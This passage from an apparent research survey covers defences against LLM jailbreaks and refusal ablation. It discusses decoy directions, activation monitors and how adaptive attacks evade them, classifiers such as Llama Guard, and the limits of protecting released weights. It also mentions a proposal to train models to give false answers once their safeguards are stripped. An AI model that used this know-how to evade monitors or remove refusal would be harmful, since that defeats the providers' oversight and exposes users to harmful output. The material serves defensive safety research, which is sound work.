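The defence also worked in five other model families, where single ablation succeeded on 67 to 91% of requests before it was applied and 0 to 8% afterwards. The defence lowered Llama 3's MMLU score by about one point, and the change was smaller in most of the other models. Each run takes about two minutes on one graphics processor, although finding good settings for a new model takes several runs.

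Against text-based attacks, the defence cut the success rate of GCG suffixes from 28% to 2%, but automated rewriting still succeeded on 38% of requests, down from 55%. The decoys do not help a model recognise a harmful request in unfamiliar wording.

Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker has no copy of the model from before the defence was applied. This can hold for a new release, but if the model is already public, an attacker can download the unprotected version. They also exclude attackers who fine-tune the model.

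RepBend's results differ widely between research groups. In the table, it answered 98% of harmless requests that sound harmful. In Chua and colleagues' tests on two other models, it refused 88% and 100% of such requests. Both results may be right, because the models and training runs were different. But a new defence can look much better or worse depending on how well its developers reproduced the older defences they compared it with.

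Young describes a related idea, which is to train the model to give false answers to most hazardous requests if someone removes its safeguards. The model would still stop refusing, and a judge who can't check the answers would score the false ones as successful attacks.

### Monitors and separate classifiers

A monitor raises an alarm when the model's activations look suspicious, but it does not change the model's behaviour. The provider can respond to an alarm by blocking the request or sending it for further checks.

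Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, tested one such detector, whose developers had reported a 0% success rate for GCG attacks in some settings. The detector missed nearly all the attacks designed with it in mind, and up to 53% of those attacks produced a harmful answer. Derya and Sunar then built a replacement that takes more measurements and tested it in the same way.

The new monitor, Representation Trajectory Verification, records how closely activations align with the refusal direction at each of the last five tokens of the prompt, in three layers. The researchers call these 15 numbers a fingerprint. They collect fingerprints from 100 ordinary harmless requests and 100 ordinary harmful ones, and the monitor flags any new prompt whose fingerprint is unusually far from both groups.

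The distance takes normal variation into account. A reading of 0.4 is suspicious at a position where harmless requests usually have an alignment between 0.15 and 0.25, but not at one where they range from −0.5 to 0.5. The distance also accounts for which readings normally rise and fall together. The monitor flags prompts that resemble neither harmless requests nor ordinary harmful ones, because the attacks on the earlier detector produced prompts of this kind. An ordinary harmful request should pass the monitor, since the model itself is supposed to refuse it.

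On Llama 3 8B, the monitor caught all 164 of those attacks with a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts. With a threshold that flags 1%, it caught 81% of them. On a service that receives a million ordinary prompts a day, those thresholds would produce about 50,000 and 10,000 false alarms a day.

The monitor needs no examples of attacks, and it also detected other kinds of attack. It caught at least 96% of prompts from six of nine standard attacks, 88% of GCG prompts, 72% from a method that evolves handwritten jailbreaks, and 58% from automated rewriting. Rewritten requests read like normal text and have fingerprints close to those of harmless requests. The model may still refuse a prompt that the monitor misses.

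Derya and Sunar then attacked the monitor with full knowledge of its measurements and threshold. The better of two attempts succeeded on 7 of 100 requests and took 13 times as much computation as the attack on the earlier detector. With a sample this small, the true success rate could plausibly be between 3% and 14%.

Derya and Sunar explain this by a conflict between the attacker's two aims, since lowering the refusal signal should make the fingerprint look less like a harmless one. Their own measurements don't fit this well, because the earlier attacks had moved harmful requests towards the harmless group. A simpler explanation is that text gives an attacker only rough control over 15 readings at once. If so, the 7% partly reflects the limits of the search, and a better search could raise it. Derya and Sunar acknowledge that all their results come from one model and that they did not test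 changing a model's input representations directly, which other researchers have done to evade similar monitors.

A monitor can track harmfulness instead of refusal. Zhao and colleagues turned their harmfulness signal into a detector called Latent Guard, which performed as well as or better than the classifier Llama Guard 3 8B across several jailbreak methods. Latent Guard needs no second large model, and the signal remained when the researchers fine-tuned the chat model to accept harmful requests. But in Chua and colleagues' tests, disguising requests in code or rewriting them lowered the harmfulness signal, so a monitor that relies on it could miss some of the same attacks that the model misses.

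A separate classifier such as Llama Guard reads the text of the request or the reply and doesn't depend on the chat model's activations. It makes plenty of mistakes, but not necessarily the same ones as the chat model. A classifier that reads replies can also catch a harmful answer even if the request passed every earlier check.

### Hosted models and released weights

For a hosted model, the results against input attacks matter most. The provider can combine a trained defence with a monitor and a classifier, and replace any of them when attackers find a way through. An attacker outside the company may not know what checks are running, which makes it harder to design an attack that gets past them. Tests should still assume that this information will leak, because the safeguards have to hold if it does.

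Providers that let customers fine-tune a hosted model also need to guard against training that weakens refusal. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) add a penalty for changes to the part of the activations associated with refusal, so that training on a new task mostly affects other parts. They report that the fine-tuned models have attack success rates comparable to those of the original models and perform competitively on the new tasks. Zhao and colleagues' monitor could also help, since it still works after fine-tuning has weakened refusal.

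Releasing the weights removes most of these defences. Anyone running their own copy can leave out the monitor and the classifier, and ignore a fine-tuning method designed to preserve refusal. The only defences left are changes to the weights, such as training under ablation, fail-closed training, HARC and decoy directions. An attacker can study the changed weights for as long as they like and alter them further.

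A defence against one way of changing the weights may not protect against another. Young cites tests of defences designed to stop attackers from fine-tuning a model to comply. In these tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the best of many abliteration edits still succeeded on 79 to 98% of requests, compared with 99% without any defence. Muhamed and colleagues tested the decoy defence against several forms of ablation but not against fine-tuning. A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights would need results for both kinds of attack, from tests in which the attackers know which defence they face.
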